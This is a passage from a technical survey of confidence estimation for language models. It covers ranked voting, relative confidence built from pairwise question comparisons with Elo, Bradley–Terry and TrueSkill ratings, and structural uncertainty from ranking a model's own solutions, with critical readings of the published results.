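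On 4,230 questions, with one of the models and 32 responses per question, the VisConf vote corrected 110 of the majority vote's errors but changed 53 answers from right to wrong. All the corrections were on questions where fewer than half of the responses were right. Where at least half were right, weighting the votes could only do harm, and it changed 24 answers from right to wrong.

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, replace the fixed formula with a small ranking model, which they train on questions with known answers. Their method, RISC, ranks the distinct answers to a question by five features:

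- the length of the answer;
- its number of votes relative to the leading answer;
- its distance in meaning from the average of all the answers;
- whether any step of the reasoning strays from the rest;
- how many intermediate steps the responses that reach the answer have in common.

With 99 responses per question from a Llama model, RISC was 6.8% more accurate, in relative terms, than the majority vote on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and things. It was 8.0% more accurate on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 3.6% more accurate on MATH500, a selection from MATH. Accuracy on PopQA is around 35%, so the gain there is a little over two percentage points. RISC needed only 18 responses per question on PopQA to beat a majority vote over 99.

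The learned ranking does not carry over well from trivia to mathematics. With results averaged over every response count from 1 to 99, a ranker trained on MATH500's training questions was right on 59.8% of the test problems. Rankers trained on PopQA and HotpotQA were right on 52.4% and 49.9%, respectively.

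## Relative confidence, which asks the model which question it is surer of

Pair-Rank and ranked voting rank competing answers to one question. Someone who has answers to 250 questions and time to check only 25 needs a ranking across questions instead. Stated confidence gives only a rough ranking because models use so few values. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) asked GPT-4 to score its confidence from 0 to 1 on 12 question-answering datasets. GPT-4 used eight different values and gave 0.9 for half of the questions, so its scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones within that half.

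They tested the effect of these ties by using the token probabilities of another model, Llama 2, to order the questions that GPT-4 had scored equally. This raised the average selective AUC from 0.805 to 0.830, which was 86% of the gain from the best mixture of the two models' scores. AUROC rose only from 0.65 to 0.69, so ties were only part of the problem. AUROC would still be 0.875 if half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones shared a single score and every other pair of right and wrong answers were in the correct order.

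Shrivastava and colleagues proposed relative confidence estimation in 2025. The method asks the model to compare two questions instead of scoring its confidence on each: "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They argue that a model has little training in telling 85% confidence from 90%, and that choosing between two questions is easier because each serves as a point of reference for the other.

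### From matches to scores

The model first answers every question. A program then pairs each question with $n$ others chosen at random, shows the model each pair along with its answers, and asks which question it is more confident about. Each reply counts as a match that one question wins and the other loses, and a rating method turns the results into one score per question.

With 250 questions and $n=15$, there are 3,750 matches, which cover at most 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs. The program picks 15 opponents for each question and uses each question as an opponent about 15 times, so each question appears in about 30 matches.

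Shrivastava and colleagues tried three rating methods. Elo, which chess players use, starts every question at 1000 and updates the scores $S$ of the winner $w$ and the loser $l$ after each match:

$$P(w \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(S_l-S_w)/K}}, \qquad P(l \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(S_w-S_l)/K}}$$

$$S_w \leftarrow S_w + K\,(1-P(w \text{ wins})), \qquad S_l \leftarrow S_l - K\,P(l \text{ wins})$$

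The two probabilities add up to one, so the winner gains exactly what the loser gives up. (This is the version in the paper's algorithm. An equation in its main text has the two scores the other way round, which would give the stronger question the lower chance of winning.)

Suppose the model picks the question about Kazakhstan's capital over the one about Palau's. Both start at 1000, so each had a 0.5 chance of winning. With $K=400$, the Kazakh question rises to 1200 and the Palauan one falls to 800. The model then picks the Australian question, still at 1000, over the Kazakh one. The Australian question's chance of winning was $1/(1+10^{0.5})$, or 0.24, so it gains 400 × 0.76 = 304 points and the Kazakh one loses 304. If the Kazakh question had won, as expected, it would have gained only 96.

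The result depends on which match comes first:

| Question | Elo after the two matches | Elo with the matches in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1304 | 1200 |
| Kazakhstan | 896 | 1104 |
| Palau | 800 | 696 |

The ranking is the same, but the gap between Australia and Kazakhstan is 408 points in one case and 96 in the other. The effect is so large because $K$ sets both the scale of the ratings, for which chess also uses 400, and the size of each step, for which chess typically uses 10 to 40. Going through the matches several times gives scores more chance to settle, but the default setting was a single pass.

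The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem by fitting all the matches at once. Its formula for win probability is the same as Elo's if a question's strength is $10^{S/K}$, although the paper describes the two as different. The methods differ in how they are fitted. A small penalty on extreme values prevents a question that won all its matches from getting an infinite strength.

TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, represents each question's score as a normal distribution instead of a single number. The mean is the best estimate of the score, and the spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. The spread shrinks with more comparisons, so a surprising result changes the estimate more for a new question than for one that has been compared many times.

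### Results on five models

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the method on five models and 14 multiple-choice tasks, using 250 questions from each task. The tasks covered science, mathematics, medicine, law, social science and common sense. They compared the method with two baselines. In the first, the model states a confidence score directly. In the second, called self-consistency, the model gives 15 answers with stated confidences at temperature 0.7, and a program combines them into one answer and one score. The table shows averages over the 14 tasks, with TrueSkill as the rating method.

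| Model | Selective AUC: direct | Self-consistency | Relative | AUROC: direct | Self-consistency | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

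The paper's main reported gains in selective AUC are 3.5 percentage points over direct scores and 1.7 over self-consistency. These figures use the best rating method for each model, but TrueSkill alone gives almost the same gains, 3.5 and 1.6 points. The gain over direct scores is clear for every model except Claude, where it is about one point.

The evidence for an advantage over self-consistency is much weaker. Llama accounts for more than half of the average gain, which falls to 0.8 points without it. By AUROC, relative confidence beats self-consistency only for Llama and Gemini. The other three models do slightly better with self-consistency.

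AUROC and selective AUC probably give different results because the methods score different answers. Self-consistency chooses its answer from 15 samples, while relative confidence keeps the answer from the direct prompt, and selective AUC depends on accuracy as well as ordering. For Llama, self-consistency raised AUROC by 0.20 over direct scores but selective AUC by only 0.01, which suggests that its combined answers were less often right. In college chemistry, its selective AUC fell from 0.585 to 0.486. Part of Llama's gain in selective AUC therefore probably comes from better answers, although its AUROC shows that the ordering improved too.

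Relative confidence did best on science questions. In chemistry, it raised Llama's selective AUC to 0.751. Self-consistency tended to do better on common sense questions. On CommonsenseQA, it gave Llama a selective AUC of 0.920, compared with 0.870 for the best relative confidence method.

More matches helped up to a point. At 5, 10 and 15 calls per question, Llama's lead over self-consistency with the same number of calls was 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 points, and GPT-4o's was 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8. The choice of rating method mattered less, changing each model's average by at most one point. TrueSkill was best for three models, Bradley–Terry for Gemini and Elo for GPT-4o. Shrivastava and colleagues recommend starting with TrueSkill.

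Asking GPT-4o to explain its choice lowered selective AUC from 87.2% to 86.8%, and the model sometimes invented evidence that made it confident in both answers. Hiding the answers and asking which question was harder lowered the AUC to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for direct scores. Much of the method's success therefore depends on the model seeing both answers, which is closer to grading them than to judging which topic it knows better.

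### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the full procedure on models released in 2026, but the problem it addresses persists. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that stated confidence is still coarse. GPT-5.2 gave 95 out of 100 for 42% of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68%, though only 79% of those answers were right. For each of the six main models, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies.

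Even so, AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 for direct scores in the table above. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but there is probably less room now to improve on stated confidence. Dai and Wang also found that all seven models they tested on this point separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on one of 0 to 100. Since offering fewer values helps, a lack of available values can't be the main problem. Changing the scale also requires no extra model calls, whereas relative confidence needs many.

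The closest independent test of the comparison itself is by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1-mini which of two questions it was surer of, without combining the results into ratings. For pairs with one right and one wrong answer, they measured how often the model picked the question it had answered correctly, which can be compared with the AUROC of its stated confidence. They then trained separate copies of the model to compare questions and to state confidence, using questions from the first three datasets in the table.

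| Dataset | Stated confidence | Pairwise choice | Stated, after training | Pairwise, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Before training, the comparison was better on four of the six datasets, by a wide margin on GSM8K and LegalBench. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was slightly worse than chance. The model had to choose before writing its answers, which made the task harder than the one Shrivastava and colleagues used.

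After training, stated confidence was better on four of the six. This fits the argument that models state confidence badly because they lack practice, but it also means that a developer who can train the model may not need comparisons. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other, so Steyvers and colleagues concluded that the model learns them as separate skills.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) compared the two formats on a related task. Six open-weight models judged how hard medical licensing questions are for human candidates, either by rating each one from 0 to 100 or by choosing the harder of two. Scores from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices matched the real difficulty better than the ratings did for all six models on one exam and five on the other. The best model's rank correlations on the two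 exams were 0.42 and 0.44 from comparisons, and 0.35 and 0.41 from ratings.

Most of the models reached about 95% of their final correlation once each question had been in 10 to 15 matches. That would correspond to an $n$ of 5 to 8 in the procedure of Shrivastava and colleagues, which starts $n$ matches for each question, so that each appears in about $2n$. More matches did not help when a model judged poorly. On one exam, the correlation for Gemma 3 was 0.06 after five matches per question and the same after 40. Extra matches reduce random error in the ratings, but they can't correct a model's wrong preferences.

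### What a rating means outside its batch

A rating depends on the other questions in the batch. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest and dividing by the range:

$$\text{confidence}_i = \frac{S_i - \min(S)}{\max(S) - \min(S)}$$

Confidence always ranges from 0 for the weakest question to 1 for the strongest. If the Australian, Kazakh and Palauan questions have Bradley–Terry strengths of 6, 2 and 1, their confidences are 1, 0.2 and 0, even if the model answered all three correctly. Adding a question about the capital of France, with a strength of 21, would lower the Australian question's confidence from 1 to 0.25, although its answer and its record against the other two are unchanged.

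The rescaled figures are not win probabilities either. Putting 1 and 0.2 into the Bradley–Terry formula would give the Australian question a 5/6 chance of beating the Kazakh one, but the fitted chance is 3/4.

None of this affects selective AUC or AUROC within a batch, but it matters to anyone who reads 0.8 as an 80% chance of being right, or who compares a score of 0.6 from an algebra batch with 0.6 from a law batch. Adding more matches would not reveal the model's overall accuracy, since a model that got every question right could produce the same preferences as one that got every question wrong.

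A sample of questions with known answers would supply it. A developer could mark, say, 100 of the answers and fit a curve from strength $s$ to the chance of being right:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\ln s)}}$$

Here $a$ sets the general level of accuracy, which the matches do not determine, and $b$ measures how quickly accuracy rises with strength. If $b$ were near zero, the ordering would be useless for finding errors. A hundred labels give only rough estimates. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error on overall accuracy alone is about nine percentage points either way.

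In a different setting, Steyvers and colleagues also found that labels corrected the scale of a model's confidence without changing its ordering. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence, using either the raw agreement between its sampled answers or the accuracy associated with each level of agreement. The accuracy-based version had an ECE 0.27 lower on average, but practically the same AUROC.

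Relative confidence already uses labels to a small extent. When a dataset had at least 100 spare questions, Shrivastava and colleagues used 100 of them to tune the rating methods for the best selective AUC.

A new question has no rating until the model has compared it with others. A service that answers questions one at a time would need to keep a bank of rated questions and have the model compare each new question with some of them. Xiong, Walker and Jiang describe this arrangement for new exam questions. A fixed bank would also stop ratings from shifting with each batch, and if the model's answers to the bank's questions were marked, the bank could provide the curve as well. The service would need to renew the bank when users started asking about different subjects.

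Relative confidence would still need many more model calls than stated confidence. Scoring 250 questions with $n=15$ takes 4,000 calls, including the original answers, compared with 250 for stated confidence. The number of calls grows in proportion to the number of questions if $n$ stays fixed, but would grow with the square if every pair were compared. Self-consistency with 15 samples takes a similar number of calls, but each generates a whole answer, while a comparison needs a longer prompt and only a one-sentence reply.

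### Overconfidence in code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) uses relative confidence to test whether models share the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves most. The study gave six models, including Mistral 7B, GPT-4o and o1, multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It measured overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy, taking confidence either from the models' stated scores or from Elo and TrueSkill ratings based on about five comparisons per question. The comparison prompt did not include the model's answers.

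The study reports that weaker models were more overconfident, and that overconfidence was greater in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript. The strongest models looked underconfident by the relative measure.

That last result may come from the scaling. Elo updates only transfer points between questions, so the average rating stays at 1000 however accurate the model is. After rescaling, the average confidence will be around 0.5 if the ratings spread evenly on both sides. A model with 30% accuracy would appear overconfident by 0.2, and one with 90% accuracy underconfident by 0.4, even if both ordered their questions perfectly. The problem affects comparisons between languages less, because the ratings can still show that a model is more confident about Python questions than COBOL questions, but the overall confidence level from which the study subtracts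 accuracy is arbitrary.

Two details in the paper raise further doubts. Under its printed Elo rule, the loser's rating falls by $K$ times the winner's expected chance of winning, so in the example above the loser would drop fewer points after an upset (96) than after an expected defeat (304). The paper also gives identical correlations and p-values for the 37 languages and the six models, including a correlation of 0.775 with a p-value of about 2 in 100 million. With six models, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of roughly 0.1.

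The finding about rare languages is still plausible, because the same pattern appeared in stated confidence, which does not depend on rescaling within a batch. The relative scores add little support. To measure overconfidence with these scores, the researchers would first have had to use a separate set of marked answers to convert the ratings into probabilities.

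## Structural uncertainty, which asks the model to rank its own solutions

Structural uncertainty measures how consistently a model ranks several of its own solutions to one question, whereas relative confidence is based on comparisons between its answers to different questions. Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, proposed the measure for a case that answer entropy misses. A model solves a problem five times and gets 20 each time, but 20 is wrong. Because the answers agree, answer entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. When the model ranks its five solutions several times, however, the solution that came first in one ranking comes last in another. Chaudhury and colleagues treat this instability as a sign of unreliable reasoning.

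One real example is an arithmetic problem with six minus signs outside nested brackets. The right answer is 100,001, but all five of Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions gave −99,999. Four miscounted the minus signs and the fifth misread the grouping. When Claude compared the first two solutions, it preferred one in two trials and the other in two others, and cited clarity as the reason for both choices.

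### From five solutions to a score

The procedure has six steps:

1. The model solves the problem five times at temperature 0.7, with a different prompt each time. The prompts ask it to check its work, think aloud, ask itself guiding questions, split the problem into parts, or start from a simpler analogy.
2. A program draws a random spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all five solutions without forming a loop. This takes four links, and each link is a pair to compare.
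3. The same model, now at temperature 0, reads each pair, picks the better solution and states a confidence from 0 to 100.
4. The program fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the four results.
5. PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, turns the strengths into five scores that add up to one.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 with a new tree until it has five trials.

Comparing every pair in every trial would take 50 comparisons, and the trees reduce this to 20. A tree also connects all the solutions, so the program can estimate how any two would compare, even if the model never judged that pair.

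The fourth step uses a penalty on extreme strengths, as relative confidence does. The penalty is always needed here, because results on a tree can't form a cycle, so some ordering agrees with all four of them and the fitted strengths would otherwise move apart without limit. Writing each strength as $e^{\theta_i}$, the program maximizes

$$\sum_{i \text{ beat } j}\ln\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}-\frac{1}{2C}\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

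with $C=1$. A larger $C$ means a weaker penalty.

For the fifth step, imagine a visitor who moves from solution to solution. From solution $i$, the visitor usually moves to another solution $j$ with a probability proportional to the fitted chance that $j$ beats $i$. The other 15% of the time, the visitor jumps to a solution at random. The PageRank score $\pi_j$ is the share of time spent at solution $j$:

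$$\pi_j=\frac{0.15}{N}+0.85\sum_{i\neq j}\pi_i\,\frac{P(j\text{ beats }i)}{\sum_{k\neq i}P(k\text{ beats }i)}$$

The visitor lands on strong solutions more often, so those solutions get higher scores. As with Pair-Rank, the scores add up to one even when every solution is wrong.

The paper describes the sampling in two ways. In the main text, the model writes five solutions once and then compares them in five trials, and the limitations section also counts five generations per question. In an appendix, every trial repeats the whole process, including generation, which would take 25 generations. The first reading is more likely, because the worked examples follow the same five solutions through all the trials. It also suits the measure better, because if each trial used new solutions, "solution 3" would be whatever the third prompt produced in that trial, and a change in its rank could reflect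 a change in the text.

### Ambiguity within a trial and instability between trials

The five trials give five sets of scores, $\pi^{(1)}$ to $\pi^{(5)}$, with an average of $\bar\pi$. Chaudhury and colleagues take the entropy $H$ of that average and split it into two parts:

$$H[\bar\pi]=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[\pi^{(m)}]}_{\text{ambiguity within trials}}+\underbrace{H[\bar\pi]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[\pi^{(m)}]}_{\text{instability across trials}}$$

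Ambiguity is high when each trial spreads the scores evenly over the solutions. Instability is high when the scores change from one trial to the next. Instability can't be negative, because the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies.

Here is the split for three questions, each with three solutions and two trials.

| Question | Scores in trial 1 | Scores in trial 2 | Ambiguity | Instability | Total |
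|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Second | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Third | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The model ranks one solution clearly first in each trial of the first question, but not the same one, while on the second question it ranks no solution clearly first in either trial. Total uncertainty is the same for both questions to two decimal places, so they differ only in how that total is split.

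The total can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of solutions, which is 1.61 for five solutions. If no solution wins consistently, the average scores are nearly equal and the total is close to that limit. Any rise in instability must then come with an almost equal fall in ambiguity.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Chaudhury and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 20B, Amazon Nova Premier and Qwen 3 32B. Five of the eight benchmarks were mathematical: MATH-500, three sets of American competition problems (AMC-23, AIME-24 and AIME-25), and Math-Synth, a set of 993 generated arithmetic problems like the one above. The others were MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, in which the model also received a set of documents.

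Instability alone was usually a weaker score than answer entropy. On MATH-500, its AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 across the five models, compared with 0.69 to 0.84 for answer entropy. The main results therefore use combined scores. One adds instability to answer entropy. Another subtracts answer entropy from ambiguity to measure confidence, so high values mean that the answers are probably right.

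The largest gain over answer entropy in selective AUC was 13.4 percentage points, for Nova Premier on AMC-23. The gain for Qwen on AIME-25 was 12.0 points. On MATH-500, the gains ranged from 0.8 points for Claude to 3.9 for GPT-OSS. On HotpotQA, the combination did worse than answer entropy for the strongest models, by 9.7 points for Claude and 4.6 for DeepSeek.

These figures appear to use whichever of three combinations did best for each model and benchmark. The two largest gains come from a combination based on the total, for which the paper gives no formula. With that combination, Claude would lose 15.8 points on HotpotQA. With the combination based on ambiguity, Qwen would lose half a point on AIME-25. A developer has to choose one combination in advance and should expect smaller gains. The contest sets are also small, with 40 problems in AMC-23 and 30 in each AIME set, so a few questions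 can move the result by several points.

The comparison is also uneven because answer entropy needs five model calls per question, while the combined score needs 25. Chaudhury and colleagues did not test answer entropy with 25 samples. With only five, answer entropy can take just seven values, one for each way of splitting five answers into groups of matching answers, so many questions tie. Almost any informative extra score would help order the tied questions, as Shrivastava and colleagues found when they used a second model to break ties in GPT-4's stated confidence.

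The ablations, which change one setting at a time, mostly support the chosen settings. On the AIME problems, performance levelled off at about five trials in tests of up to 20. On Math-Synth, values of $C$ below 1 worsened the score, while values from 1 to 10 made little difference. PageRank raised selective AUC by an average of 0.015. Replacing Bradley–Terry with TrueSkill changed selective AUC by an average of 0.012 for the structural scores and 0.015 for the combinations.

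Raising the number of solutions from five to ten made performance worse. Chaudhury and colleagues attribute this to noise from sampling at a high temperature. Another possible explanation is that the trees compare a smaller share of the pairs. Four comparisons cover 40% of the pairs among five solutions, while nine cover only 20% of the pairs among ten.

### What counts as unreliable

To compute AUROC, Chaudhury and colleagues call a question unreliable if any of its five sampled answers is wrong. This definition strongly favors answer entropy. If two samples disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so any disagreement makes the question unreliable. The only unreliable questions that answer entropy can miss are those with five identical wrong answers.

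On AMC-23, answer entropy had an AUROC of 1.00 for all five models, so there were no unanimous wrong answers. Yet the largest gain in selective AUC occurred on that benchmark. Qwen's gain on AIME-25 also occurred without unanimous wrong answers. Both gains must come from better ranking of questions on which the samples already disagreed. They may be useful, but they are not evidence that structural uncertainty catches the errors it was designed for.

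The published AUROCs allow a rough test of the intended case. Let $u$ be the share of unreliable questions on which all five answers are the same wrong answer. Those questions tie with the reliable ones at zero entropy, and a tie counts half, so

$$\text{AUROC of answer entropy}=1-\frac{u}{2}$$

Adding instability changes only the order among the unanimous questions. Even a 4/1 split has an entropy of 0.50, which is much larger than typical values of instability. If $a$ is the AUROC of instability among unanimous questions alone, then

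$$\text{AUROC of the combination}=1-u+ua$$

For Claude on MATH-500, answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.816, so $u$ is 0.37. The combination had 0.843, so $a$ is 0.57.

| Model on MATH-500 | AUROC of answer entropy | AUROC with instability added | Estimated $u$ | Estimated $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.816 | 0.843 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.759 | 0.784 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.694 | 0.718 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
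| Nova Premier | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.817 | 0.853 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

By this estimate, instability separates unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones only slightly better than chance. The calculation assumes that the program treats equal answers in different notation, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same. If it did not, some reliable questions would have nonzero entropy and the estimates would change. The same calculation is too uncertain to use for Math-Synth, because two of the paper's tables give different AUROCs for answer entropy on the same model, such as 0.948 and 0.986 for Nova Premier.

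A direct test would take only the questions with unanimous answers and check whether instability is higher when the answer is wrong. Chaudhury and colleagues report this for four examples, all from Claude. They give an instability of 0.035 for an arithmetic problem that Claude got wrong and 0.001 for a similar one that it got right, a ratio of about 30. The scores they print for each trial give 0.024 and 0.002, a ratio of about 14. Instability is higher for the wrong answer either way, as predicted, but two arithmetic problems can't show how often this happens.

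Chaudhury and colleagues also tried looser definitions of an unreliable question on three benchmarks. When they called a question unreliable only if fewer than three of the five answers were right, the combination based on ambiguity mostly lost its advantage over answer entropy. Its AUROC was higher in two of the 15 pairings of model and benchmark, the same in six and lower in seven, whereas under the strict definition it had been higher in 12.

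### Why ambiguity goes with correct answers

Accuracy correlated negatively with instability and positively with ambiguity. For Claude on MATH-500, the rank correlation with the share of correct answers was −0.37 for instability and +0.42 for ambiguity. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest that ambiguity can be a good sign in mathematics because several sound solution paths remain in competition.

The two correlations have opposite signs partly because of how the measures add up. The total of instability and ambiguity has an upper limit and is often close to it, so a question with more instability tends to have less ambiguity. The two correlations are therefore largely the same finding with the sign reversed.

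The positive correlation also has a simpler explanation. If some of the five solutions are right and others wrong, a competent judge prefers the right ones and the scores concentrate on them. If all five are right, the judge has little reason to prefer any of them and the scores stay even. High ambiguity would then indicate that the solutions are equally good, whether or not they take different paths. The arithmetic problem that Claude got right fits this account, since Chaudhury and colleagues describe the differences between its five solutions as purely stylistic. But five equally bad solutions would also get even scores, so ambiguity can't tell the two cases apart.

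Chaudhury and colleagues compute the combined score by subtracting answer entropy from ambiguity, because ambiguity correlated positively with accuracy on the benchmarks. They gave ambiguity the same sign for every model and task, which limits the room for tuning, but they chose that sign after seeing results on the evaluation data. A fairer test would fix the sign on some benchmarks and measure the gain on others.

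### Sources of instability other than the model's judgment

Even a judge that never changes its mind can produce instability, because each trial compares different pairs. Suppose a model always prefers solution A to B, B to C, and A to C. Three solutions have three possible trees, and with $C=1$ they give these scores:

| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 0.360 | 0.341 | 0.299 |
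| A with B, A with C | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| A with C, B with C | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.277 |

In the second row, B and C tie because each lost once to A and they were never compared with each other. In the third row, A and B tie. Averaging over the three trees gives a small instability of about 0.001, all of which comes from the choice of pairs.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing the best of several solutions, describes the same problem. With few comparisons, a solution's rank can depend on which other solutions it was compared with. The method therefore sets a minimum number of comparisons for every solution, then uses the remaining comparisons on pairs with similar scores. It also gives a comparison more weight when the model's ratings of the two solutions are further apart. In a random tree over five solutions, by contrast, about half of the solutions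 appear in just one comparison.

The order of the two solutions in the prompt can also affect the verdict. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) handles this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and keeping a preference only when the verdicts agree. It also lets the judge state no preference, since a forced choice between two equally right or equally wrong solutions adds noise. The judge in structural uncertainty must pick a winner even when it gives a confidence of 50, which its prompt defines as meaning that the solutions are equally good.

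The 20 comparisons would be enough to avoid both problems. Five solutions make ten pairs, so the model could compare every pair once in each order. This would remove the variation between trees and show how much the verdicts depend on position. With the random trees, about a third of the pairs come up only once or not at all in five trials, so the trials can't show whether the model's verdicts on those pairs are consistent.

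Some instability may come from the computers that run the model. Verdicts can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, which should make them identical. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four judges the same pairs of answers ten times at temperature 0. The verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that Chaudhury and colleagues tested, differed in 5% to 10% of the comparisons between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's differed in 0.13% on one benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro's differed in about 5% overall, but in about 40% on the pairs where its verdict ever changed.

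Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences and the way a cloud service groups requests, although the experiments did not isolate one. Close choices are the most sensitive to such effects, and the arithmetic example had many of them, with 80% of Claude's stated confidences at 65 or lower. A developer who measured instability on one service might get a different value for the same model on another.

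The published scores don't match the printed formulas for the fit. According to an appendix, the Bradley–Terry version ignores the judge's confidence, so each comparison counts as one win whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure. With $C=1$, a solution that lost all four comparisons would score 0.13, and one that won all four would score 0.25. Ambiguity would depend only on the pattern of wins and always lie between about 1.59 and 1.61, and instability could never exceed 0.02. But in the arithmetic example one solution scored 0.055 in one trial, and Chaudhury and colleagues report instability above 0.10 for some Math-Synth questions. Their program must therefore weight the results in some way that the formulas leave out.

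### Replacing the judgments with random ones

Chaudhury and colleagues checked whether the signal comes from the model's preferences or from the rest of the procedure. They kept the trees, the fit and PageRank, but picked each winner at random and gave it a random confidence between 51 and 99. The table shows AUROC on Math-Synth.

| Model | Ambiguity, real | Ambiguity, random | Instability, real | Instability, random |
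|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.984 | 0.488 | 0.923 | 0.510 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.896 | 0.743 | 0.840 | 0.747 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.756 | 0.557 | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| Nova Premier | 0.943 | 0.530 | 0.866 | 0.482 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.850 | 0.511 | 0.732 | 0.512 |
| Average | 0.886 | 0.566 | 0.806 | 0.568 |

For Claude, Nova Premier and Qwen, replacing the models' judgments with random ones lowered AUROC to about 0.5. This is good evidence that almost all of the measure's signal came from the models' preferences among the solutions.

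DeepSeek's result needs another explanation. Winners picked at random carry no information about the question, so a score built from them should have an AUROC of 0.5. DeepSeek's AUROC stayed near 0.74 in three repeated runs, so something else in the procedure separated reliable questions from unreliable ones. Missing solutions may be the cause. The experiment limited each solution to 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek R1 tends to reason at length, so it may have run out of space on hard problems. If the program then ranked fewer solutions, the entropy would be lower for that reason alone. The paper doesn't report how many solutions were incomplete.

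The test also doesn't separate the effect of changes in the model's verdicts on the same pair from the effect of the trees, because it replaces the verdicts but samples pairs the same way. Recording one verdict for each of the ten pairs and reusing those verdicts in every trial could have isolated the tree effect, since any remaining instability would come from the trees.

### The collapse on HotpotQA

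On HotpotQA, instability was close to zero and ambiguity close to its maximum for all five models, whether the answers were right or wrong. Chaudhury and colleagues call this a collapse and attribute it to the task, because a model searching a fixed set of documents for a fact does much the same thing whatever the prompt, while different prompts can produce different derivations in arithmetic.

In one example, Claude had to name the university where a group that recorded a Christmas song with Kristen Bell originated. In all five solutions, it identified the group as Straight No Chaser but reported that the documents did not name the university. The right answer was Indiana University. The solutions differed only in presentation, and Claude stated a confidence of 52 in most of its comparisons. Its scores for the five solutions stayed between 0.195 and 0.208 in every trial.

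An uninformative score should do little harm in the combination, since it would only break ties at random. Claude's loss of 9.7 points suggests that the structural scores ranked some wrong answers among the safest. The Christmas song example shows how this could happen. The judge has no basis for ranking five identical reports of a missing fact, so they get the lowest possible instability and almost the highest possible ambiguity, and the combinations treat both as signs of a right answer. The loss could also partly reflect how the program ordered the many questions that tied at zero entropy.

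Chaudhury and colleagues propose using the collapse as a diagnostic. When instability is near zero and ambiguity is near its maximum, a developer should rely on answer entropy or a similar measure instead. This could work for a whole benchmark, where a developer can see that nearly every question has the same scores, but it doesn't work for a single question. The arithmetic problem that Claude got right had an instability of 0.001 and an ambiguity of 1.607, while the HotpotQA example had an instability below 0.001 and an ambiguity of 1.609. Nearly identical scores can therefore mean either that the answer is reliable or that the measure has failed.

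### Stable rankings of right and wrong solutions

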